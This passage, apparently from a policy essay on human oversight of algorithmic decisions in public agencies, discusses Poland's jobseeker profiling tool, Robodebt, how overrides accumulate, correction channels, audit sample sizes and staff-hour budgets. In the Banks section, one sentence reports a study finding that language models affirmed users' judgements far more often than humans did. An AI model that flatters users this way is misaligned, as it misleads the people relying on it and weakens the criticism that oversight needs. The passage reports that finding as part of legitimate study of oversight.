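Knowing the person also did not always help that person. The form listed 22 reasons why someone might find it difficult to take up work, but homelessness was not among them. Some counsellors ticked the nearest available answer, such as "too much competition" for a man whom employers rejected because he had no address. Others asked whether he also had a problem that was on the list, such as poor health. A third approach was to make sure that homeless people ended up in the third profile, whatever their score. Counsellors who did this used a true and relevant fact that the model lacked to exclude homeless people from most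 programmes.

An internal ministry report shows a fault that no interview could have revealed. The developers had tuned the formula to put about 60% of people in the second profile and 20% in each of the others. A person's profile therefore partly reflected how the ministry wanted to divide its budget, although the law referred to individual needs. The correction came from outside the jobcentres. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, campaigned against the tool, the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against its legal basis in 2018, and the government dropped it in 2019.

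### Banks and the people around the loop

Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that the quality of oversight depends more on relationships between people than on the single human and single system that many accounts concentrate on. These are the relationships that professionals who use a system have with each other, with its developers, and with the people affected. Banks builds on the organisational researchers Pakarinen and Huising, who hold that expertise arises through interactions and is not something a professional simply carries from place to place.

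The double counting in the county's software shows why this is attractive. If two officials and a mother compare their suspicions and tell the developer, they may uncover a failure mode that no training course could have taught, because nobody knew about it yet.

Banks thinks AI may weaken these contacts. A precise-looking score or a fluent answer can make asking a colleague seem unnecessary. Banks also cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than humans did, and users preferred the models that did this. Someone who gets used to such agreement may find a colleague's criticism harder to take.

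Some of the evidence on individual overseers counts against this view. The bail judges shared a court and the same training, yet some did consistently worse than others. That looks like a stable difference in skill, although the better judges may also have had better colleagues to consult. The screening teams in Douglas County talked to each other constantly, but often used the conversation to explain away a score they didn't like. Banks would probably answer that good relationships include friction and conflict, which those meetings may have lacked. But unless someone can recognise a good relationship before seeing how the decisions turn out, any outcome can be explained by calling the relationships good or bad afterwards.

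An agency could test the idea by giving all its officials the same written notes on the model's known faults and randomly choosing half of them to meet the developers and a panel of parents every month. After six months, all the officials would review the same set of cases with planted errors. If both halves caught the same number of errors, the relationships would have added nothing to the notes. If the half with meetings caught faults the notes didn't mention, Banks would have a strong case.

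Robodebt suggests that people who spot problems also need the authority to act on them. Taylor could contact the head of the department and did, but contact alone was not enough. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban similarly observe that the caseworkers best placed to spot problems tend to have little authority over an agency's wider practices.

### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Errors it suits | Main weakness |
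|---|---|---|
| Frontline staff learn the model's inputs | Missing facts, some wrong records | Staff can know the list and still count a fact twice |
| A separate team audits samples and overrides | Bias, decline, wrongly chosen targets | Slow, and small groups need large samples |
| Affected people can send corrections | Wrong records, missing facts, sometimes an unlawful rule | Those who need it most may be unable to use it |
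| Frontline staff report faults to developers | New software faults, early signs of decline | Depends on the developers acting on the reports |

Teaching officials which inputs the system uses takes little time. One three-hour session for 60 officials takes 180 staff hours. A clear list of inputs would have corrected the Douglas County workers' mistake about criminal records, but the bail judges had such a list and still double counted. An agency should therefore expect this teaching to prevent some mistakes but not others.

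An audit team needs many cases to measure the error rate for a small group. Suppose it reviews 400 random decisions a month and finds that 10% were wrong. The true rate is probably within about 3 percentage points of that. But if a minority group accounts for 5% of decisions, the sample will contain only about 20 of its cases, and the margin for that group will be about 13 points. To get a 3-point margin for the group, the team would need to review 400 of its cases. If the agency makes 10,000 decisions a month, that is most of the group's 500 monthly cases. The team could instead collect the cases over several months, but it would then find any bias later.

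The team should check the overseers as well as the model. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues for continuous assessment of whether human control is effective, and warns that oversight without such assessment could make things worse for the people affected. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, explain how the effects of a few overrides can accumulate. They distinguish the strategic decision-maker, who chooses an algorithm to serve a social goal, from the practical decision-makers, who make the final decisions about individuals and may not know the goal.

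For example, an agency has 200 training places for 1,000 jobseekers, and its algorithm recommends giving 100 of them to women. Counsellors may change at most 5% of the 1,000 recommendations, or 50. Moving a place from a woman to a man uses two changes. If the counsellors use all 50 this way, 25 places move, and the women's share falls from 50% to 37.5%. Each counsellor may have made only one or two such changes, for reasons that sounded sensible in each case, so only someone who looks at all the changes together can see the result.

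Tschiatschek and colleagues suggest that the strategic decision-maker could plan for overrides by choosing the algorithm with the best worst-case result. The decision-maker would then prefer an algorithm that would reach 75% of the goal if everyone followed it, and could fall only to 70% after overrides, to one that would reach 80% but might fall to 60%. This is cautious because it ignores the good that overrides can do. An agency that knew its counsellors mostly improved on the algorithm would be wrong to plan for the worst. An agency can find out whether they do only by comparing the outcomes of overrides with those of similar cases in which the counsellor agreed with the algorithm.

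Corrections from affected people can work well on a large scale. Polish clinics use an online system to check whether a patient has health insurance, and GISWatch reports that the system's data have led to thousands of mistakes. A patient whom the system wrongly rejects can sign a statement, see the doctor anyway and bring proof within two weeks. This mostly works, but the check relies on a national identity number, which some legal migrants don't have. Homeless people may also lack the documents.

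The Polish procedure also gets the order right, because the patient sees the doctor before the paperwork is done. Robodebt asked people to correct their records too, but if they did not respond, the software used the average and the debt stood. A correction channel protects people only if silence doesn't count as agreement and whoever receives the correction can reach a different answer. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban note that US officers who hear benefit appeals often defer to the algorithm or have no other criteria left to decide by.

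Reports to developers take little effort and can prevent the same error in thousands of later cases. The Allegheny workers compensated for some of the faulty scores case by case, but that did not fix the database queries. For reports to lead to repairs, developers must be required to reply by a set date, and the agency must have the right to stop using the score in the meantime.

### What 2,000 hours would pay for

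If an agency makes 10,000 decisions a month and one official spends 12 minutes on each, about the length of a screening meeting in Douglas County, the reviews take 2,000 staff hours, or about 13 full-time officials. If five people discuss each case together, they take 10,000 hours. The same 2,000 hours could instead pay for a mixture, with times that are only illustrative:

| Work | Cases a month | Minutes each | Staff hours |
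|---|---|---|---|
| A brief check of every decision | 10,000 | 3 | 500 |
| A full review, including a phone call | 2,000 | 30 | 1,000 |
| An audit of randomly chosen decisions | 400 | 45 | 300 |
| Answers to corrections from affected people | 240 | 40 | 160 |
| Work on fault reports with the developers | 20 | 120 | 40 |

The mixture covers more of the six errors than the uniform review does. Twelve minutes is long enough to read a file but hardly long enough to reach a teacher by phone, and reading files one at a time will not reveal a bias. Under the mixture, however, 8,000 people get only three minutes each. An official can catch an obvious mistake in three minutes, but the agency should not tell those people that someone has considered their circumstances.

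Much depends on how the agency chooses the 2,000 cases for full review. If it takes only the cases the model is least certain about, it may miss the family with the aunt. It could reserve some full reviews for people who ask for one, some for cases where a caller mentions a recent change, and some for decisions that would do the most damage if wrong. It should also pick a few hundred cases at random, because this is the only way to learn what the three-minute checks are missing.
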